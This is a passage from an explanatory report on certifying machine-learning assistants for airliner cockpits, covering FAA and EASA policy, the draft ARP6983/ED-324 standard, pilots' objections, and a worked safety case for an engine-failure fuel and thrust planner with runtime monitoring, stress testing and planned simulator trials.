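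The clearest example of the American approach is a planning assistant from Collins Aerospace, a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. It replaces a calculation that needed much more computing power. Collins described the network's design, operational domain, training data and test results. The FAA then agreed how this evidence could meet its requirements and recorded the agreement in an issue paper, a document that settles such questions for one project. The function is at software level D, which means a failure would have only a minor effect.

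According to *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), Kyle Ford of Collins said the company chose this function to test the approval process rather than for its usefulness, and approval took more than a year of work with the FAA. The case shows that an adviser built with machine learning can be approved under the existing process, though the published accounts come largely from Collins employees. The case was also unusually easy because the network replaced a known calculation, so engineers could check its answers against the original's as often as they liked. They have no comparable set of known answers for the best diversion airport after an engine fire.

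In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six properties that it wants developers to measure in the finished model, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report:

- how closely its output matches the correct answers
- how it behaves inside and outside its operational domain
- how large an error to expect in use
- how much statistical confidence the results support
- how much the output changes when an input changes slightly
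- whether the data cover the full range of valid inputs

The roadmap scheduled two draft policy documents for late 2024 and position papers on particular uses of AI for early 2026, but gave no date for general guidance. For learned systems whose failure would be more serious, the FAA thought agreed methods might be possible between 2027 and 2029. The biggest challenge, in its view, is showing that a model has no harmful behaviour beyond its intended function. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research that ended in September 2024, also describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

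### The shared standard, ARP6983/ED-324

Aircraft makers sell in both the United States and Europe, so they want one process that both regulators accept, as they accept DO-178C for ordinary software. Since 2019, a joint committee of the American standards body SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE has been working on a machine-learning equivalent, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe.

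Engineers usually draw the development process as a V. They work down one side from broad requirements to detailed design, then up the other, testing each stage. The standard adds a second V for preparing the data and for training and checking the model, so the diagram looks like a W.

According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the standard's first edition will cover only supervised learning on the ground, at software level C or below. A learned fuel model could fall within that scope, but a system trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) could not. The committee left human factors out of the standard.

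The standard is also late. The committee received about 1,800 comments in a first ballot that ended in April 2025, and in August 2025 it aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate report on human factors has the same target date, and one on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

EASA wants the draft standard finished in time to support its rules, while the FAA thinks it focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on testing the finished product. The FAA's concern is reasonable, because a developer can document every training step and still produce a model that fails on hot days. But tests can miss rare conditions, and a record of the training data may show that the model was given no examples of them. A developer selling in both markets should prepare both kinds of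 evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for manufacturers, warn that repeating the approval work for each regulator could make some useful systems too expensive to build.

### Objections to the draft rules

The most basic objection comes from the pilots' association ECA, which told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers and warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited authority. EASA has answered this only in part in its published statements. The agency points out that it limits the severity of possible failures, forbids learning in service and requires human oversight. But its draft also covers Level 2 systems, which the ECA opposes because they can act by themselves while a pilot supervises. The objection is weaker for Level 1 assistants, where the pilot makes every decision.

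The ECA rejects systems whose reasoning nobody can trace, a rule that would exclude most large neural networks if taken strictly. EASA also requires explanations, but according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it accepts that it may be impossible to fully explain a model's internal logic. In that case, it expects extra safety measures to cover the remaining risk.

EASA's position is reasonable for a model with a narrow task and a reliable check on its output. If a network recommends a poor cruising altitude, the FMS and the routine fuel checks limit the harm. The ECA's position is stronger for emergencies that no test covered, because test results are then weak evidence of whether the advice is right. If nobody can explain the advice either, the crew have no good reason to follow it.

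Pilots and regulators may also disagree over data. Learning assurance and monitoring both require large numbers of recorded flights. The ECA wants these recordings used only with pilots' collective consent and never to punish pilots. It also wants payment if a company profits from them. EASA's statements to Halldale cover data quality and the handling of personal information, but not payment. If pilots refused to share recordings from difficult flights, developers would lose some of the examples they most need.

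### When a human in the loop is not enough

EASA told the Asian and Pacific authorities that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests they ask developers whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. For a planning assistant, that means asking whether a busy crew would have the time, information and inclination to reject bad advice.

EASA's levels describe an AI's formal authority, not its influence on the pilots' decision. The German diversion assistant was at Level 1B because the pilots made the decision, but in practice its recommendation of Hanover often determined their choice. An assistant that only requires the pilot to press "accept" has the same level as one that first asks the pilot to name an airport, although pilots are much more likely to over-rely on the former.

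Approval rules for cockpit assistants would benefit from a principle that EASA applies to software used by aviation organisations. Under that principle, a tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool should meet a standard that matches the risk. In the cockpit, this would set a higher standard for an assistant that uses a single fuel gauge to calculate how long a crew can hold than for one whose route a controller checks, even though both are at Level 1B.

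Developers could then claim credit for the pilot catching wrong advice only to the extent that they had tested this. They would give crews wrong advice in a simulator, under realistic workload, and count how often the crews followed it. Neither the levels nor the first edition of ARP6983/ED-324 specifies how many crews to test or how often crews may follow wrong advice.

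## A worked safety case for a fuel and thrust planner

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The safety case in this section covers a hypothetical assistant for a twin-engine airliner. After an engine fails in cruise, the assistant recommends a thrust setting for the other engine, an altitude and a diversion airport. All figures for the assistant are illustrative.

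### Intended function and operational domain

An airliner that loses one of its two engines at 37,000 feet usually can't stay there. The crew sets the highest thrust the other engine can sustain and lets the aircraft descend slowly to an altitude it can hold, perhaps 24,000 feet. The three recommendations depend on each other. Less thrust means a lower altitude, which usually shortens the range and leaves fewer airports within reach. The lower altitude may also be unsafe over mountains.

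The developer defines the intended function narrowly. Once the crew has confirmed the failure and finished the urgent checklist steps, the assistant must display, within ten seconds, up to three airports that the aircraft can reach with its final reserve intact. For each airport, it shows a thrust setting, an altitude, and lower and upper estimates of the fuel left on arrival. The developer doesn't claim that the list includes the best airport, because nobody could verify that.

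The operational domain covers one aircraft type with one engine version, at weights from 45 to 79 tonnes, with one engine shut down and the other healthy. It excludes fire, fuel leaks and damage to the wings or controls, and it requires weather reports less than an hour old. Outside these conditions, the assistant displays a plain table of airports and recommends nothing. No sensor can reliably detect all structural damage, so the crew has to confirm that the aircraft is handling normally.

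### The hazards

| Hazard | Severity if the crew follows the advice | Likely cause | Main barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude too low for the terrain | Catastrophic | Wrong weight or temperature, or an error in the terrain data | Runtime monitor, then the ground-proximity warning |
| Too little thrust to hold the altitude | Catastrophic over mountains, otherwise major | Data for another engine version | Crew sees the aircraft sinking |
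| Too much thrust for too long | Hazardous | Wrong engine limits | Engine gauges and the engine's own control computer |
| Airport out of reach | Catastrophic | Faulty gauge, undetected leak, or a fuel model for two engines | Comparison of two fuel calculations |
| Runway closed or too short | Hazardous | Outdated airport notice | Dispatcher or controller |
| Advice for the wrong kind of failure | Hazardous | Remaining engine is also damaged | Crew confirms the failure first |
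| No advice in time | Minor | Search takes too long | Time limit, then the plain table |
| Crew neglects flying the aircraft | Major | Advice appears during urgent tasks | Display stays blank until the checklist is done |

Several of these hazards are far worse than "minor", so the developer can't offer the assistant as a tablet application and needs to have it certified as part of the aircraft.

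The search can also make the planner underestimate the fuel needed to reach an airport. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested 13 planners that search for actions using a learned model of a simulated world. Seven of them often found a plan that worked and then replaced it with one that failed. In all 82 cases where the researchers could compare the two plans, the search had found errors in the model that made it rate the failing plan higher.

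Fuel predictions have a milder form of the same problem. Suppose flying to any of 20 airports requires the same amount of fuel, and each prediction has a random error with a standard deviation of 100 kg. The airport with the lowest predicted burn will need, on average, 187 kg more than predicted. With 100 airports, the average shortfall rises to about 250 kg, so searching more airports makes the lowest prediction less reliable. The developer should therefore recalculate the fuel for each chosen airport with a separate model before displaying it.

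### An independent check of every plan

NASA faced a similar testing problem with Remote Agent, software that controlled the Deep Space 1 spacecraft for short periods in 1999. The spacecraft would carry out the software's plans without anyone approving them first. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) explains that a planner can fail by finding no plan in time or by producing an incorrect one.

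A timer is enough to detect a missing plan, but the team built a separate program to detect incorrect ones. Spacecraft engineers reviewed a set of requirements in plain English, the testers translated these into formal logic, and the program checked every plan against them. Testing the plans only against the planner's own model would have missed any mistake in that model. According to Tech Briefs, the program also cross-checked redundant information within each plan and reported how the plan had met or broken each constraint.

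For the engine-failure assistant, a different team should write the checker and use different data, such as the manufacturer's tables for flight on one engine. The checker would confirm that the runway is long enough, the altitude clears the terrain and the fuel lasts. It would still miss anything the written requirements omit. If nobody wrote down that the airport must have room for the aircraft, the planner and the checker would both accept a full airport.

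This kind of checker works regardless of how the plan was produced. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that in December 2025 the Perseverance rover covered 456 metres in two drives along routes planned by a language model. Before sending the commands to Mars, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*. A crew with a failed engine, by contrast, needs an answer in seconds, so developers have to do most of the checking before the assistant enters service.

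### What a developer can prove

Ideally, the developer would prove that the planner can never break a requirement. Smith and colleagues thought this might be possible for some requirements but almost certainly not in general. More limited proofs are practical, as a later NASA planner shows. Since October 2023, software on Perseverance has rescheduled the rover's activities when they finish early or late. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that the team proved the scheduler always finishes running. To make the proof possible, they replaced one open-ended calculation with a lookup table. They also rejected a more efficient way of timing the schedule because the gain didn't justify the extra complexity and testing.

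The developer of the engine-failure assistant could similarly prove that it always answers within ten seconds and never displays an airport that fails the runway, terrain or fuel check. If the assistant contained a neural network, the developer might prove a simple property of that network. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of proving that a collision-avoidance network always advises climbing when both aircraft are in level flight and the other one is below.

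These proofs assume that the input data are correct. If a crew entered −52 °C on a 16 °C day, as at Belfast, the proofs would still hold, but the recommended thrust could be dangerous.

### Covering the scenarios

Twenty inputs with five possible values each give about 95 trillion combinations. For a similar problem, the Remote Agent team chose a set of tests that included every pair of input values at least once. Each test covers many pairs, so a few hundred tests can cover all the pairs in a system with 80 inputs. The team also added tests that changed one value at a time, which made the cause of a failure easier to find.

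Together, these tests found 88% of the known faults that led to a missing or incorrect plan, but only about half of those in the planner's search engine and its connections to other software. One fault they missed depended on three values: the time to start the spacecraft's engine, the time until its next navigation pictures and the time it needed to turn. The airliner assistant could have the same weakness. It might handle any two of a heavy aircraft, warm air and mountains, yet choose too low an altitude when all three coincide.

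The team needed nearly six work-weeks for 289 tests, but running them took only about half a working day. It spent most of the time updating the tests after design changes and working out why plans had failed. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026) describes the same bottleneck in testing new spacecraft, where simulations produce more results than engineers can review. A developer therefore has to budget for computing time and for people to investigate failures.

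The Perseverance team had an advantage because the rover had already been working on Mars for over a year. Parjan and Gaines (2024) report in *In OBP We Trust* that the team converted real plans into tests for the new software. They verified 154 requirements with 32 groups of tests. They started on a simple simulator and repeated the tests on a more detailed one that ran six times faster than real time. Where the detailed simulator wasn't realistic enough, they used copies of the rover's computers and a nearly identical rover on Earth.

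An airline could supply similar material. The developer would replay recorded flights, simulate an engine failure every ten minutes and see what the assistant recommended. The failures also need to vary. *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026) describes a simulator that produces 19 kinds of engine fault in a light aircraft, including leaks and cracks that grow over time. An airliner version could test whether the assistant withdraws its advice when the second engine starts to lose oil.

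The scenarios must also include slow pilots. TCAS, which tells airline crews to climb or descend to avoid a collision, is designed for crews who respond after five seconds. A crew choosing an airport might take five minutes, during which the aircraft covers 30 nautical miles or more. The developer should test whether each recommendation is still safe after a realistic delay, and the planner should display when it expires.

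### Searching for failures

A developer can use adaptive stress testing to search for failures. A program repeatedly changes the conditions in a simulation and learns which changes bring the system closer to failing. It looks for likely failures because an assistant that fails in ordinary weather needs fixing more urgently than one that fails only in a rare storm.

Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, applied this to the part of a new FMS that predicts the aircraft's path. For flights from San Francisco to Los Angeles, the search program picked up to 12 waypoints and the wind at each. It scored each complete flight plan with this formula:

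score = log(probability of the flight plan) − distance from failure

The distance becomes negative once the system fails, so a worse failure scores higher. The program also multiplies a failure's score by 100. The search records which opening waypoints led to high scores and explores them further, while still trying new ones.

The researchers counted a failure when the FMS gave a turn length that differed by more than ten feet from the length implied by the turn's angle and radius. This let them find errors without knowing the correct path. They ran each of four test methods 5,000 times.

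| Method | Failures found |
|---|---|
| Routes from the navigation database | 0 |
| Random flight plans | 5 |
| Random plans, adjusted towards earlier near-failures | 24 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 |

In one failure, two waypoints were only 486 feet apart, and the predicted turn continued about three nautical miles past where it should have ended. Developers normally use the navigation database to look for such faults, but it had revealed none.

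The 4,394 failures don't mean that the FMS fails 88% of the time, because the search repeatedly returned to weaknesses it had already found, and many of the failures involved duplicate waypoints. Moss and colleagues also tested the path predictor alone, so they couldn't tell whether the rest of the FMS would have caught the errors. They present the method as an addition to the requirements-based tests used for certification.

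For the engine-failure assistant, the search program could control the wind, fuel gauge faults, air traffic control delays and airport closures. The distance from failure would be the fuel left on landing minus the final reserve. Suppose one simulated flight runs low because of a headwind with a probability of one in a million, and another because of two moderate wind errors and a short delay, with a combined probability of one in a thousand. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −13.8 and −6.9, so if both flights land with the same fuel, the search ranks the second, more likely flight higher. An engineer writing tests by hand might easily overlook this combination because no single part looks dangerous.

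Researchers have since extended the approach to estimate how often a system fails. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) tested a neural network that finds runways in camera images. The software built a statistical model of the conditions in which the network failed, used it to choose the next test, and weighted each predicted failure by how often its conditions should occur. In 999 runs, it found 571 failures and estimated a true failure rate of 0.58%, at which random testing would have found about six. The researchers were using the method to supplement FAA certification work on an autonomous cargo aircraft.

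That test varied only the approach angle and the distance to the runway. An assistant with 20 inputs would need a much larger search. The estimated rate would also be wrong if the developer misjudged how often storms or closed runways occur. But developers now have more tools for this work. Katz and colleagues list uses of adaptive stress testing on self-driving cars and language models, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ships. If the search finds no failure, the assistant may be safe, or the simulator may lack the conditions that would make it fail.

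### What the runtime monitor blocks

Testing won't find every fault, so the aircraft also carries a runtime monitor, a small certified program that checks each recommendation before the crew sees it. It blocks an altitude that the aircraft can't hold on one engine or that clears the terrain by less than 2,000 feet, a thrust setting above the engine's limit, and a runway that is too short. It also blocks an airport that the aircraft would reach with less than its final reserve fuel.

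For the fuel check, the monitor compares the gauge reading with a running calculation of take-off fuel minus fuel burned, and uses the lower figure. Suppose the gauges show 3,600 kg and the calculation gives 3,000 kg. The proposed airport is 30 minutes away, the engine burns 2,500 kg an hour, and the approach needs another 300 kg. The aircraft would land with 2,050 kg by the gauges but only 1,450 kg by the calculation. Both exceed the 1,100 kg reserve, so the airport passes, but the monitor warns the crew about the 600 kg discrepancy because there may be a leak.

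Monitors of this kind work well for limits that engineers can express as numbers. Aerospace America reports that test pilots tried to take the US Air Force's X-62 VISTA aircraft past set limits on altitude, position and g-force, and its monitoring system stopped them every time. That system controls the aircraft, whereas the assistant's monitor only filters advice. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, a 2026 paper on flight tests with the same aircraft, cites ASTM F3269, an industry standard for such monitors.

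The monitor can't detect that an airport is full, that a runway has just closed or that a better airport is missing from the list. It would have accepted Hanover in the German experiment. If it used the same wrong value as the planner, it would miss the error, as the take-off checks did at Melbourne. It therefore needs its own data sources where the aircraft has them.

A strict monitor may raise too many false alarms. Suppose 1% of recommendations are dangerous, and the monitor flags 90% of those but also 5% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 recommendations, it would flag 90 dangerous ones and 495 good ones, so about 85% of its warnings would be false. Crews would soon learn to ignore a warning they could override. Blocking the flagged advice prevents crews from overriding the monitor, but it sometimes removes the best airport during an emergency. In that case, the assistant should still list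 the airport in the plain table, with the failed check beside it.

### The pilots in the calculation

The risk from bad advice is a product of several rates:

harm per flight hour = engine failures per hour × share with dangerous advice × share of that advice accepted × share missed by other barriers

Suppose an engine fails in cruise once in 100,000 flight hours and the assistant gives dangerous advice in 1% of those cases. Crews accept 40% of it, the same share as in the Cheyenne route experiment, and the monitor, dispatcher and other barriers miss one case in ten. The result is:

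10⁻⁵ × 0.01 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 4 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

This is well within the limit of 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous failure but four times the limit of 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic one. The assistant therefore fails the test if the bad advice could cause the aircraft to hit a mountain.

The result looks good mainly because engines rarely fail. If the assistant gave dangerous advice after every engine failure, no crew should use it, yet the figure would rise only to 4 × 10⁻⁷. The safety case therefore also needs a limit on the risk of harm per emergency. Here, the assistant would cause harm in one engine failure out of 2,500, and the developer would have to show that it prevents more harm than it causes.

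The multiplication also assumes that the barriers fail independently. Suppose a fifth of the dangerous advice comes from an outdated report that the dispatcher and the monitor also use, and they both miss all of it. Together they still miss one in ten of the rest. The combined miss rate is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, which nearly triples the risk. If the crew relies on the same report, they will also accept more than 40% of that advice.

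### What a run without failures proves

Each rate in the calculation needs evidence, and small rates need a great deal of it. If something goes wrong with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If 32 pilots all reject a dangerous recommendation, as many as 9% of similar pilots might still accept it. To show a failure rate below 10⁻⁵, researchers would need the 300,000 failure-free trials already mentioned for the learned fuel model. With one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, so they would need about 470,000 trials.

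As with the fuel model, the trials must resemble conditions in service. Nicola Muscettola of NASA told McHale that a bug appeared in Remote Agent during its flight in May 1999, although the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing it. By the rule, 3,000 clean runs put the bug's rate below one in 1,000. The team may have been unlucky, or the ground tests may not have reproduced the conditions that triggered the bug. Smith and colleagues report that the planner itself had no faults in flight, but say they still had no objective measure of its reliability.

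A computer can run 300,000 simulated engine failures, so evidence about the planner is limited mainly by the simulator's realism. Each crew trial needs two pilots and a simulator, so a developer can run far fewer of them, too few to prove that crews almost never accept bad advice. The safety case should therefore assume that crews often accept it, and rely on the planner and monitor to make dangerous advice rare.

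### Why crews may catch less as the planner improves

Suppose the developer reduces the rate of dangerous advice from 1% of engine failures to 0.1%. If crews still accepted 40% of it, the harm before other barriers would fall from 0.4% of engine failures to 0.04%. But crews may check less when bad advice is rare, and the remaining errors may be harder to spot because the developer will have removed the obvious ones. If crews accept 80% of the dangerous advice, the harm is 0.08%, which is only a fivefold reduction even though dangerous advice is ten times rarer.

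A small improvement in the planner could even increase harm. If dangerous advice falls by a third, to 0.67%, while acceptance doubles from 40%, harm rises from 0.4% to about 0.53%. Acceptance can't exceed 100%, so it can grow by a factor of 2.5 at most. Cutting dangerous advice by more than that factor therefore reduces harm, provided the other barriers don't weaken. The developer can allow for complacent crews in the safety case by assuming that they accept all advice, which raises the risk in the earlier example from 4 × 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸.

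### A simulator trial with planted errors

A trial can show whether crews do better than this worst case and whether the assistant helps them overall. The design below uses 120 airline crews in full-motion simulators, 80 with the assistant and 40 with only today's cockpit equipment.

Each assisted crew handles 20 engine failures over several weeks and gets dangerous advice on one of them. Each planted error comes from the hazard table, for example a recommendation to land on a closed runway or a fuel figure that ignores a leak. The information needed to catch the error must be available in the cockpit. If it isn't, the safety case should assume that crews accept the advice, and no trial is needed. The crew must not know that any of the flights contains an error.

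To measure the effect of repeated exposure, half of the assisted crews meet the error on their second flight and half on their twentieth. With 40 crews in each half, the trial has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 20% to 50%, but would probably miss a rise from 20% to 30%. Pilots make far more than twenty flights over years of service, so the acceptance rate on the twentieth flight may still underestimate the rate among experienced users.

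**High-demand phases.** Half of the crews in each group receive the bad advice just after the urgent checklist, while descending towards mountains and talking to a controller. The other half receive it in level flight, with time to spare. Comparing them would isolate the effect of time pressure, which the icing experiment couldn't do.

To measure the catch rate, the researchers count a planted error as caught only if the crew identifies the problem or finds the conflicting information. In the German diversion experiment, two pilots who received no recommendations avoided the trap by luck. To tell luck from checking, they record what each pilot opens and looks at. They also count how often crews reject good advice, because a crew that always ignored the assistant would avoid every planted error.

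**Workload.** Pilots fill in the NASA-TLX questionnaire after each flight. Wang and Pinto list task performance and physical measurements as other ways to gauge workload, but warn against inferring it from performance alone. The trial could also record heart rate and how quickly the crew notices an unrelated warning. If pilots feel less busy with the assistant but take longer to notice the warning, the assistant may be taking up too much of their attention.

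**Control group.** The 40 crews without the assistant face the same engine failures, so the researchers can compare how often each group heads for an unsuitable airport or descends too low. Planted errors are more common in the trial than dangerous advice would be in service, so the researchers need to weight the results by how often good and bad advice would occur in service. Suppose crews make a dangerous choice in 10% of flights without the assistant, 3% with good advice and 40% with bad advice. If 1% of the advice in service is bad, the assisted rate is 0.99 × 3% + 0.01 × 40%, or about 3.4%, which gives a risk ratio of 3.4% / 10% = 0.34. Regulators accept a similar ratio as a measure of safety for collision-avoidance systems. Testing another 40 crews with only the plain table of airports would show how much of the benefit came from the recommendations.

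If four of the 40 crews tested on their twentieth flight accept the dangerous advice, the observed rate is 10%, but the 95% upper limit is about 21%. The safety case should use 21% or a higher figure, since pilots in a simulator expect trouble. Dividing the 40 crews among four kinds of error would leave only ten for each, and even if none of those ten accepted the advice, the upper limit for that kind would be 26%.

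This trial would need 240 pilots, more than seven times as many as in the German experiment. A developer who can't afford that could run a smaller trial to find design problems, and could assume in the calculation that crews accept all bad advice.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

Introducing the assistant gradually would expose problems that the simulator missed. Katz and colleagues report that the developers of ACAS Xa, the planned successor to TCAS, flew 279 scripted encounters and then tested the system in normal operations with airline pilots for nine months. The nine-month test still showed that parts of the alerting and tracking software needed changes. The Perseverance team ran three short trials of its new planner on Mars before it took over, and trained more than 150 staff.

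Engine failures are too rare for an airline to learn much from them quickly. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have about 30 engine failures in cruise each year. Even if the planner gave no dangerous advice in a year, it could still do so in 10% of failures over the long run. The airline should also run the planner in the background on normal flights, as NASA did with TAP, and have it plan as if an engine had just failed. Analysts can later find out whether the chosen runway was open and compare the forecast with the actual weather. They can't measure how much fuel the flight would have used on one engine, so they still have to study each real failure in detail.

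Aircraft automatically broadcast every collision-avoidance instruction, which lets regulators and researchers collect the instructions. The engine-failure assistant should store the data that accident investigators need, along with any options the monitor blocked and what the crew did. Without a record of the blocked options, nobody would know how often the monitor had prevented an accident or ruled out a good airport.

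The airline and regulator should agree on the conditions for withdrawal before the assistant enters service, when nobody is yet under pressure to defend it. They could include these:

- If dangerous advice gets past the monitor even once, the airline turns off recommendations across the fleet until engineers find the cause.
- If fewer than 85% of 1,000 background fuel predictions fall within their 90% ranges, the airline stops displaying arrival fuel. With independent flights and an accurate model, chance would almost never produce such a low result.
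- If crews in recurrent training accept planted errors more often than the safety case assumes, the airline removes the ranking and keeps the plain table.
- If an engine modification or software update takes the assistant outside the tested configuration, it stays off until the developer has repeated the relevant tests.

Withdrawing the assistant is safe only if crews can manage without it, so they need to practise diversions with the plain table and the paper checklist. The Perseverance team kept its old planning method available after switching to the new software. According to Chien, no fault had forced the team back to it by September 2025, after 10,688 scheduling cycles. The team did use it when the Sun came between Earth and Mars.
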